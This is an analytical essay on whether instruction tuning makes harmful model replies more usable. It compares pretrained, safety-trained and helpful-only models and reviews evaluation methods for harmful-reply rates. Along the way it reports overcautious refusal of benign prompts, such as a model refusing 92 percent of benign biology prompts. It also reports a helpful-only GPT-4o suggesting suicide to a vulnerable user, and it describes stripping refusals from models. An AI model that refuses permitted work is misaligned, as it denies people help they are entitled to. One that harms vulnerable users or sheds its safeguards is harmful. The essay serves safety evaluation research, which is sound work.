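# Instruction following as a multiplier of harm from language model outputs

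## The two models being compared, and the claim about them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, the program learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word (a "token") across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. Later stages turn it into an assistant that does what its users ask. These stages usually include some training to refuse dangerous requests, which makes harmful answers rarer. They also make answers clearer and more complete, and the method doesn't limit that improvement to harmless subjects.

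The comparison is between a pretrained model with no further training and an instruction-tuned model built from it. The later stages of training may have made harmful answers less frequent but the remaining ones more useful to the person who wanted them. Anyone judging whether those stages made the model safer has to weigh both changes. The result depends a good deal on which version of the tuned model someone has in mind.

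### Four kinds of model

A *pretrained model*, or base model, has had only the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-3 is the classic example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. If a pretrained model is given a question about repairing a bicycle brake, it continues the text in some likely way, which may or may not be an answer.

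An *instruction-tuned model* is trained further on requests paired with good answers, and it responds to the brake question with steps for fixing the brake. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the example answers. Ouyang and colleagues went further when they tuned GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The contractors then ranked competing outputs, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the second scored highly. Training the final model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Most of the information in InstructGPT's answers, about brakes or anything else, must therefore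 have come from pretraining.

InstructGPT received very little training to refuse requests. Its developers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and they let the model produce harmful or dishonest replies when a user asked for them.

A *safety-trained model* is an instruction-tuned model that has also learned to refuse harmful requests. The extra training can be small. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 hostile test questions, had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, mostly refusals, and mixed varying numbers of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred safety examples, about 3 percent of the mix, made Meta's LLaMA model substantially safer. Too many made it refuse innocent questions that looked dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. Safety training can also teach alternatives to flat refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals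 to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes models that offer cautions, safer alternatives and whatever information falls within safety limits. In the bicycle brake example, a safety-trained model should behave like any other instruction-tuned model.

A *helpful-only model* is an instruction-tuned model trained to comply whether or not a request is harmful. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI made one from GPT-4o. The developers filtered safety-relevant questions and refusals out of the tuning data, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering every query. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls such models "railfree" if any guardrails in the surrounding system are also off. Evaluators need these models because refusals hide what a model can do. Helpful-only models also exist outside the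 laboratories. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* covers Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that sells AI it advertises as unwilling to say no.

These labels simplify how the models behave. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note that the helpful-only version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, still refused in some domains. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study of several such models, found that a helpful-only version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful prompts. Pretrained models also refuse some requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, they refused 48 percent of harmful requests, compared with 90 percent for chat models, and both groups refused 3 percent of harmless ones.

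### How a pretrained model fails to answer

Suppose someone types a question about a bicycle brake that rubs against the wheel. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, list four things that pretrained models tend to do with a request, and the brake shows how each would look:

- The model repeats the question, perhaps in slightly different words.
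- It adds more questions, as if the page were a repair forum's index: why the lever feels soft, when to replace the pads.
- It supplies surrounding context, such as a paragraph on the difference between rim and disc brakes, and never gets to the repair.
- It answers in an unhelpful form. "Adjust the cable" is true, and no use to a person who does not know which way to turn what.

Real outputs look much like this. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) gave three pretrained models a prompt asking for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, an overworked student. Qwen3-8B produced a stray line about enticing donors. Llama-3.1-8B produced another question, about how Clara could decide what to do. Gemma-3-12B continued with exam instructions that promised partial credit for good ideas. Some coding prompts produced no text because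 they ended with a mark that closes a block of code, which the models apparently treated as the end of the document.

GPT-3 did something similar when Ouyang and colleagues gave it a short program and asked about the purpose of one list in it. It wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. They chose that prompt to illustrate the failure, though, and report that GPT-3 answered the same question about half the time. The pretrained model could answer the question, but not reliably, so a user willing to try again would often have got an answer. Putting a few worked examples before the request also helped, though contractors still preferred InstructGPT's output most of the time.

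Tuned models have the reverse problem. When Cheng and colleagues gave them an unfinished sentence, the models sometimes commented on the scene or offered to elaborate instead of continuing the sentence. Tuning changes what kind of text a model treats as the right response to a prompt, and people who have a request nearly always want that change.

The same failures occur when the request is harmful. Wang, Chen and colleagues write that pretrained models rarely reject such requests but often give a malicious user nothing helpful. "Rarely" seems to conflict with the 48 percent refusal rate in *Base LLMs refuse too*, but the two works tested different models, and the rate evidently varies from one pretrained model to another. On either account, a reply that is not a refusal may still be useless.

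### The multiplier claim

The worry that instruction following cuts both ways is as old as InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "making language models better at following user intentions also makes them easier to misuse." Bianchi and colleagues put it more strongly: a model that developers tune without regard to safety is bound to enable harm, because the better it follows instructions, the easier it is to get harmful content out of it. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

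1. Some of the people who send requests to a language model want to do harm.
2. A pretrained model often gives them text that is off topic, fragmentary or thin, even when it does not refuse.
3. Instruction tuning makes replies more relevant and more complete, and this carries over to the harmful requests that the tuned model still answers.
4. A reply helps someone do harm only so far as that person can act on it.
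5. Therefore a harmful reply from the instruction-tuned model does more harm, on average, than one from the pretrained model.
6. This increase outweighs any fall in how often harmful replies occur.
7. Therefore the instruction-tuned model has the higher expected harm.

Line 5 is the *weak form* of the multiplier claim, which concerns *conditional severity*, the average harm of a reply given that it is harmful. Line 7 is the *strong form*, which concerns *expected harm*, the sum over all outcomes of probability times damage. A person can accept the weak form and reject the strong one without contradiction, but many arguments about instruction tuning wrongly treat the two as interchangeable.

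The weak form depends mostly on premise 3, which has decent support. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although its tuning data contained very little of either. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* goes further, reporting that pretrained models tuned only on harmless mathematics followed instructions on other topics. Yet some of those models often refused harmful requests, even though their tuning data contained no refusals. The ability to answer seems to generalize more reliably than the willingness to answer.

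A result from Ouyang and colleagues also looks like a small example of the multiplier. They found that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text and much more toxic when it asked for toxic text, so better instruction following amplified the effect of either instruction. However, toxic language is a poor proxy for dangerous help, because it can hurt people without anyone acting on it.

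How much premise 6 matters depends on the kind of tuned model. Training a helpful-only model pushes its refusals toward zero, while the pretrained model refuses some harmful requests and answers others badly, so harmful replies probably become more frequent as well as more severe. With no drop in frequency for the added severity to outweigh, the strong form of the claim follows almost directly from the weak one. Safety training does make harmful replies rarer, so for a safety-trained model the strong form depends entirely on premise 6.

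### From a request to damage

To see where the two models could differ, it helps to split expected harm into the steps that lead to it:

expected harm per request = (chance that the request is harmful) × (chance that it gets a harmful reply) × (chance that the reply is usable) × (chance that someone acts on it successfully) × (damage done)

Each chance is conditional on the previous step having happened, and the damage is an average over successful attempts. *Frequency* is the second factor. *Usability*, meaning how far a reply is on topic, specific, complete and correct enough to act on, determines the third. Conditional severity is the product of the last three factors. The weak form of the claim is that conditional severity rises with instruction tuning, and the strong form is that the product of all five factors does.

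A fair comparison gives both models the same requests, which holds the first factor fixed. In actual use, the requests may differ, since people with bad intentions have more reason to use a model that answers them.

It is hard to judge the last two factors from the text of a reply. Ouyang and colleagues at first had their contractors judge whether outputs were potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. They mention that even toxic text could do good if it were used to train a toxicity detector. The chain also leaves out some harm, such as abuse or bad advice that hurts the reader directly. For example, the helpful-only GPT-4o that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested sometimes suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. The chain does describe *misuse-relevant output*, which is text that could help someone who intends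 harm.

"Rarer" is ambiguous because it could describe all harmful replies or only the usable ones. At the refusal rates in *Base LLMs refuse too*, and counting every reply short of a refusal as harmful for simplicity, the pretrained model would give 520 harmful replies to 1,000 harmful requests and the chat model would give 100. If a tenth of the pretrained model's harmful replies were usable and four-fifths of the chat model's were (both shares are invented), the pretrained model would give 52 usable replies and the chat model 80. Other shares would reverse that order, so the example shows only that a fall in harmful replies does not guarantee a fall in usable ones.

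Much of the evidence on model safety cannot distinguish a pretrained model that responds to a harmful request with babble from a helpful-only model that gives a usable explanation. *HarmProfile* (2026) observes that safety evaluations center on whether a model refuses, complies or completes some harmful objective, and it collects what models produce when they do not refuse. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) labels replies to 296 clearly harmful requests by first checking whether they give usable help toward the harmful goal. A reply that does counts as compliance, even if it includes a warning or breaks off partway. Degenerate repetition gets a separate label and counts as neither compliance nor refusal. A scheme that counted everything short of a refusal as harmful would make the two models look equally dangerous.

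People who doubt the multiplier claim have three main replies. The first is that a model refusing nine in ten harmful requests prevents more harm than its better writing adds to the answers it still gives. The second, which draws on work by Wang, Chen and colleagues, is that users can prompt a pretrained model into usable answers, so its poor instruction following was never much of a safeguard and tuning adds less than it seems to. The third is that knowledge limits the damage more than instruction following does. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* gives this some support, since it reports that dangerous capabilities grew with model size among Llama-3 models stripped of their safeguards.

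## Why instruction tuning makes answers more complete

The multiplier claim assumes that tuning makes replies more relevant and complete whatever the subject. The training method gives a good reason to expect this. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After a question about a rubbing bicycle brake, the probability is split between a direct answer and everything else that could follow, including more questions. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, suggests that models produce these extra questions because pretraining data may contain lists of questions.

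### How fine-tuning moves probability onto answers

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of a request q and a good answer, whose tokens are a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ. For each pair it computes a loss:

loss = −[log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the log probability the model assigns to the next token of the good answer, given the request and the answer so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. Patel points out that pretraining minimizes the same kind of loss on a far larger body of text. The sum here leaves out the request's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than requests.

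If the model gives the first token of the good answer a probability of 10 percent, that token adds 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 90 percent it would add only 0.1, so training raises the probability. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, the combined probability of the other tokens falls by the same amount.

The model learns whatever the example answers have in common. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) assembled 1,000 pairs of requests and answers for instruction tuning. Two hundred came from wikiHow, with the title of each how-to article as the request and its body as the answer, which averaged about 1,800 tokens. Another 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, excluding answers shorter than 1,200 characters. A special token marked the end of every turn. A model that assigns high probability to such text will answer directly,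 go through all the steps in order and stop after the last one.

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this shift in probability using the "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text. Tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of some answers. Supervised fine-tuning often caused most of the reduction. In one training pipeline, it lowered the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and later training on human preferences lowered it only to 2.17. In a 13-billion-parameter model from another family, the preference stage had the larger effect. A model can also concentrate its probability on a bad answer, so a low branching factor doesn't mean the answer is good.

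The loss has no term for the subject of the request, and the effect of instruction tuning extends well beyond the subjects in the training data. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B only on writing poems from their titles, and the resulting model wrote recipes and biographies when asked. An automatic judge preferred its answers to those of a conventionally tuned Llama-2-7B 23 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The figure was 2 percent for the pretrained model and 43 percent for a model trained on answers alone, with the requests deleted. But a model tuned only on chess games did no better than the pretrained one.

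Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining already teaches which answer belongs to which request. They gave pretrained Llama-2-7B an instruction and compared the probability of the right response with that of a good response to some other instruction. The right response was more probable 80 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the tuned model. But the pretrained model gave answers of every kind too low a probability, and almost anything that makes answers in general more likely brings out the right one. They got a 24 percent win rate by combining the pretrained model with three hand-written rules, which made stopping gradually more likely, penalized repetition and shifted the probabilities of 15 words. Llama-2's pretraining data may have included instructions and answers, which would make these results less surprising. But the results were similar for OLMo, whose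 developers did not intentionally include any such data.

A developer can't stop instruction tuning from making answers to harmful requests more complete just by leaving dangerous subjects out of the tuning data.

### How small gains compound over a long answer

Suppose a complete answer takes 12 steps and a model stays on track at each step with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is complete is p¹², which is 28 percent at p = 0.90 and 89 percent at p = 0.99. Both values of p are invented, but they show how a gain of nine percentage points per step can triple the rate of complete answers.

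Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can complete with a given success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of one half, a model with p = 0.90 can complete between six and seven steps, and one with p = 0.99 about 69. So tuning should matter much more for requests that need long procedures than for those that need a single fact.

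The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that the steps are independent and that the model never repairs an error. Sinha and colleagues tested how well these assumptions fit real models by giving them a list of words with a number attached to each and having them keep a running total, one word per turn. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of an error-free run fall below 50 percent within 15 turns. Accuracy fell as the conversation got longer, even when the researchers supplied an error-free history. It fell further when the history contained mistakes, except in models that reason before answering.

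The first effect makes flawless answers rarer than the formula predicts. The second cannot make them rarer, because it begins only after an error, but it does make flawed answers worse. For example, a reply with an error at step 4 is more likely to have another at step 7. However, a flawed answer can still be usable if the reader can spot and fix the bad step.

A constant p also misrepresents where tuning helps. Yang and colleagues had a pretrained 70-billion-parameter model write answers, and let a small tuned model supply a single word wherever the large model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and afterwards the branching factor fell toward that of a tuned model. Much of the benefit of tuning therefore seems to come from getting an answer started. A pretrained model that begins a real answer half the time and then stays on track with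 probability 0.97 per step would complete 35 percent of 12-step answers. If tuning made it start every time and changed nothing else, it would complete 69 percent.

This matters for the multiplier claim because one kind of failure is easier to overcome than the other. Users can see at once when they get a list of questions instead of an answer, and can ask again, but they may not notice when an answer goes wrong at step 9.

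### How much of the answer comes from pretraining

Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. ("Alignment" here means the process of turning a pretrained model into an assistant.) Their evidence was LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned only on the 1,000 pairs. Human judges preferred its answers to GPT-4's, or saw no significant difference, in 43 percent of cases. It also did better than the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. When the team checked 50 answers by hand, 88 percent met the prompt's requirements. A thousand examples are too few to teach much about the world, so the knowledge in those answers must have come from pretraining.

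Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by having a tuned model write answers and checking how the pretrained version ranked each token. The tuned model's token was the pretrained model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the opening words of refusals. Words that carried the facts usually ranked first in both models. Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt with three worked examples that got pretrained models to answer well without tuning. But Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that models prompted this way still mostly trailed their tuned versions.

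At each position, the pretrained model was given the tuned model's text up to that point, so the 77.7 percent figure shows that it could continue a good answer, but not that it could write one on its own. A few different tokens early in a reply can change the rest of it.

I find a result from Yang and colleagues more persuasive.

With conservative token sampling, pretrained Llama-3-70B scored 78.0 percent on a set of science and mathematics questions, and the tuned version scored 78.5 percent. With looser sampling, which allows more unlikely tokens, the pretrained model fell to 63.5 percent and the tuned model to 75.9 percent. The two models seem to have had about the same knowledge, and tuning helped the model express it more reliably. The pattern was less clear for a pair of 8-billion-parameter models, where the tuned model was already nine points ahead under conservative sampling.

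The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned several models on increasing numbers of examples. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the examples ran into the thousands. They also tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On a school mathematics test, the LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7 percent of the problems and the mathematics-tuned model solved 46.5 percent, so tuning changed more than the model's general tone.

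*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this dispute comes from a vague definition of the hypothesis. The paper defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. On this definition, the hypothesis holds that, given a model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the paper reports the shortest ones found.

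Some of the programs were very small. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent on the same school mathematics test, on which none of the pretrained models had scored above 30 percent unaided. The best scores obtained from pretrained models required larger programs, about 600 kilobytes for Olmo3-7B and about 6 gigabytes for SmolLM3. After the developers' own post-training, which covers all the stages after pretraining, programs larger than roughly one kilobyte made little further difference. So the pretrained models could already perform well with the right program, and post-training reduced the size of the program needed.

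This only partly answers Raghavendra and colleagues. It allows for their finding that a few examples don't bring out a model's best performance, but does so by not specifying how short a program or how high a score the hypothesis requires. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, though the post-training data included the training problems that go with the test.

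Light tuning can probably make a model's answers more usable only up to a limit that pretraining sets. If pretraining taught a model nine of the twelve steps in some procedure, tuning can get it to give those nine reliably and in order. It can't supply the other three unless the tuning data contain them or the model can work them out. Extensive post-training can raise the limit by improving reasoning, so a modern reasoning model may differ from its pretrained version in skill as well as in format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues mention that their framework could be used to check this, by measuring how much a model shortens the shortest program for an unsafe task.

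### When tuning makes answers less accurate

The tuned model in this example will probably fill in the three missing steps with something plausible, because its training examples were finished answers. Researchers call confident false statements of this kind hallucinations, and some suspected early on that fine-tuning encourages them by training models to state facts they never learned.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) with simple questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. They first asked a pretrained version of Google's PaLM 2 each question many times, with different examples in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

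The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, before it had learned most of them, they did little damage. With longer training, accuracy fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. The fitted line implies that fully learning a training set of only unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and by about 3 points on kinds of question that the training set didn't include. Accuracy fell even on the facts the model had known best, to 56 percent after long training on unknown facts alone, compared with 96 percent when training stopped early.

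The study also counts against a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Training only on facts the model recalled most reliably gave worse results than training on facts it got right some of the time. The choice of examples affected how well the model used its existing knowledge, so the effect went beyond format.

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning a habit of answering without a basis. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in newer models, which lost about 15 points on known facts, but its evidence favors a different cause. The researchers taught a model the countries of invented places. Some names were assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random strings of characters. If the model were just learning to answer without a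 basis, both sets should have done similar damage. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the random strings. New facts seem to overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

If that is right, the errors will cluster near the subject of the new material. A developer who tunes a model on specialist answers beyond its knowledge could make it less accurate in that specialty while making its answers there look more expert.

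Ordinary instruction data had a milder effect. Kaplan and colleagues tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of requests and answers. An automatic judge then preferred the model's answers 50.5 percent of the time, up from 38.8 percent, while its accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 82.0 to 79.5 percent. Raghavendra and colleagues found a larger gap in their mathematics comparison, where a judge preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84 percent of the time although that model solved far fewer problems. A grader can therefore easily mistake a convincing answer for a correct one.

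Instruction tuning doesn't have to reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the output probabilities of an earlier version of the model, the judge's preference rose to 52.3 percent and factual accuracy rose to 85.2 percent. Ouyang and colleagues also found that on tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But this result measures how well a model sticks to a text. It is weak evidence of how well the model recalls facts from pretraining, which most requests for dangerous help would require.

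Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions in the training data with "I don't know". The tuned model then declined about 41 percent of the test questions, answered about 36 percent correctly and got about 22 percent wrong. A model that always answered got 43 percent right and 57 percent wrong. Helpful-only training may have the opposite effect, since a reward for answering every query gives a model no incentive to output "I don't know" when it lacks the next step.

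## Measuring how often each model gives a harmful answer

An evaluator can estimate how often each model gives a harmful answer by sending it harmful requests and counting the harmful replies. This works fairly well for safety-trained models, which mostly either refuse or answer. A pretrained model often does neither, so its score depends heavily on how the evaluator words the prompts and classifies replies that make no sense.

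### How to run the count

A fair measurement has four steps:

1. Choose a set of plain harmful requests, and some harmless ones as a control.
2. Fix the prompt format in advance.
3. Draw several replies to each request from each model.
4. Sort every reply into one of four groups: refusal, off-topic text, harmful but unusable, or harmful and usable.

The harmless requests show which models refuse almost everything. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biological research prompts, including benign ones. In its baseline format, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97 percent of all prompts and 92 percent of the benign ones, so its high refusal rate reveals little about how well it recognizes danger.

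The prompt format should be the same for every model, because a change of wording can affect refusal rates more than the choice of model does. In *RefusalBench*, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6 percent of the prompts in the baseline format and 86.7 percent of the same prompts in another framing. Mistral Large 3 went from 0.6 to 35.6 percent. The effect can be just as large in pretrained models. Pythia-12B, whose training data is openly documented, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite.

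Giving two models an identical prompt isn't always fair. When prompted in the chat format of its tuned version, Google's pretrained Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so researchers had to adapt the format before they could measure anything. A reasonable rule is to use the format in which each model handles harmless requests best, and to choose it before looking at any harmful ones.

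Many tests take a single reply per request, often the one the model produces by choosing the most probable token at every step. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behavior this misses. The study gave five safety-trained models the 313 plain requests in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful questions with an automatic judge. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests when tested with one such reply each, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent when 10,000 random replies were drawn per request. More draws also changed the ranking of the models, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe once the number of draws passed 1,000.

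Some of that rise could come from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 10,000 draws would produce at least one false alarm for 63 percent of the requests. The judge here probably had a lower error rate, since the same test gave only 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B. Still, anyone counting rare harmful replies should read many of the flagged ones.

Collecting more replies to the same prompts is also no substitute for testing more prompts. *RefusalBench* collected 180 replies from each model in each format by sending 36 prompts five times, and it calculates its margins of error as if all 180 were independent. Replies to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the real margins are probably wider. An evaluator can account for this by resampling whole prompts, each with all its replies, when calculating the margin.

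An instruction used by Bianchi and colleagues, which asks for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house, illustrates the sorting step. "I can't help with that" is a refusal. A paragraph on burglary statistics is off-topic text. "Get inside without anyone noticing" is harmful because it accepts the task, but unusable because it doesn't explain how to do it. A guide that a burglar could follow is harmful and usable. Separating the two harmful groups requires its own grading scheme.

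Pretrained models also give replies that don't fit neatly into any of these groups. LLaMA 1 7B, an early pretrained model from Meta, often responded to harmful requests by claiming not to understand them or not to know how to answer. Such a reply counts as a refusal if the model can answer a similar harmless request. If it can't, the reply is closer to off-topic text.

### Why off-topic text needs its own group

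Consider again 1,000 harmful requests, with a pretrained model that refuses 480 and a chat model that refuses 900. The split of the remaining replies here is invented:

| | Refusal | Off-topic | Harmful, unusable | Harmful, usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 480 | 300 | 168 | 52 |
| Chat model | 900 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The chat model gave more usable help than the pretrained model, but this can't be seen from either of two ways of totaling the results. An evaluator who counts off-topic text as a refusal will report that the pretrained model handled 78 percent of the requests safely, not far behind the chat model's 90 percent. An evaluator who counts everything except refusals as harmful will report a failure rate of 52 percent for the pretrained model and 10 percent for the chat model.

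Counting both refusals and off-topic answers as safe makes the pretrained model look safer than it is, because off-topic text is weak protection. It does as little harm as a refusal if the user sends one request and gives up, but a user who tries again or adds a few worked examples can often get the model to answer. If the model goes off topic just as often on the harmless control requests, such as a question about a bicycle brake, then the danger of the other requests isn't what causes it.

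Current graders can confuse babble with refusal and useless answers with usable ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) measures refusal with an automatic judge that scores each reply from 0 to 100. Refusals, deflections and non-answers score 0, and any direct answer scores 100, whether or not it is correct. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model responded, but it would make both mistakes on a pretrained model.

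Judging a reply by its opening words can miss refusals. The test in which pretrained models refused 48 percent of harmful requests looked for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", so it missed refusals in unusual words, which pretrained models are more likely to write. The true refusal rate is therefore probably higher than 48 percent. The other 52 percent does not measure harm, because it combines missed refusals and incoherent text with real answers.

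Bianchi and colleagues trained a model to score the harmfulness of replies, using only conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful output. The model gave high harmfulness scores to helpful replies to innocent instructions. They trained a second version with 2,000 harmless examples added, which fixed the problem, and their main results still held. Without that check, a scorer like this could make instruction tuning look dangerous just because tuned models give more helpful replies.

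### Pretrained models that refuse

The name "pretrained model" suggests something that will continue any text, dangerous or not. The measurements don't bear this out. Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, sent 200 direct harmful requests to the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models and recorded how often each refused:

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
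|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% |

The pretrained Qwen refused more often than the tuned LLaMA or the tuned Ministral. The pretrained and safety-trained versions of Qwen gave harmful answers almost equally often.

For the other two pairs, the multiplier claim holds only if a small share of the pretrained model's non-refusals were usable. Tuning cut LLaMA's non-refusals from 52.5 to 4 percent of requests, a factor of 13. Even if all of the tuned model's non-refusals were usable, it would give more usable replies than the pretrained model only if fewer than about 8 percent of the pretrained model's non-refusals were usable. For Ministral, whose non-refusals fell from 70.5 to 14.5 percent, the threshold is about 21 percent. Shares that low are plausible for a model that often babbles.

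Peng and colleagues suggest that developers now bring safety into pretraining, by filtering the data or adding examples aimed at safety. Alibaba also mixed instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models into the pretraining of Qwen2. Web pages contain a good deal of ChatGPT's output too, including refusals. But ChatGPT's output can't fully explain why models refuse before they are tuned, because LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests although nearly all its training text predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its tuned version came with long moral explanations. People on the internet sometimes decline to help each other, and a model that predicts text will learn to do the same.

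In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of pretraining data directly by pretraining 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without safety measures. They rewrote harmful web text to explain its risks, added educational pages on why certain acts are wrong and dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages. They tested the models before any tuning, and turned harmful requests into openings for the models to continue because pretrained models are best at continuing text. The standard model produced harmful text 44 percent of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11 percent. These rates cannot be compared with those of Peng and colleagues, who gave their models direct requests.

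After instruction tuning that included refusals, both kinds of model had rates near zero. Maini and colleagues then tuned them further on school mathematics problems. The standard model's rate rose to 38.8 percent, compared with about 8 percent for the model trained with the full safety recipe. Only deleting unsafe text from the pretraining data did not help, and that model's rate was 43.8 percent. A frequency measured at release can therefore be badly wrong for a model that users later tune, even if they tune it only on mathematics problems.

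### Tuned models without safety training

In an early test of instruction tuning without safety training, Bianchi and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B on ordinary instructions and read its replies to 50 malicious ones. They judged 44 of the replies unsafe. Before any tuning, the same model refused about half of the harmful requests in the other test. The two tests used different requests and graders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary instruction tuning can make harmful replies more frequent as well as better written.

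Reversing this took little data. Harmfulness scores began to fall with just 100 safety examples, well below 3 percent of the training mix, the share that made the model substantially safer. With 2,000 safety examples, the model wrongly refused more than half of a set of safe questions that sounded dangerous. The form of the examples also mattered, since models that had learned to refuse harmful questions still complied fairly often when the same kind of request came as an instruction. These results are from 2023, with small models and simple methods, and developers now do far more. They still show that a little training data can change how often a model gives harmful answers, so this frequency can differ a great deal between two models with nearly the same knowledge.

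In later work, some newer pretrained models that researchers tuned only on harmless mathematics often refused harmful requests, unlike LLaMA 7B. The most likely reason is that newer pretraining data contain more examples of assistants refusing, so a model that learns to act as an assistant also learns to refuse. But the tuning data also differed, and nobody seems to have separated the two causes.

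Helpful-only models still refuse some requests, as the helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, to a lesser extent, Claude Opus 4.5 did. *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training such models and compares the resulting model with others already optimized to avoid refusing. The new model's refusal rate was 30 percent lower than that of the best earlier model, so the earlier models must still have refused a fair number of requests.

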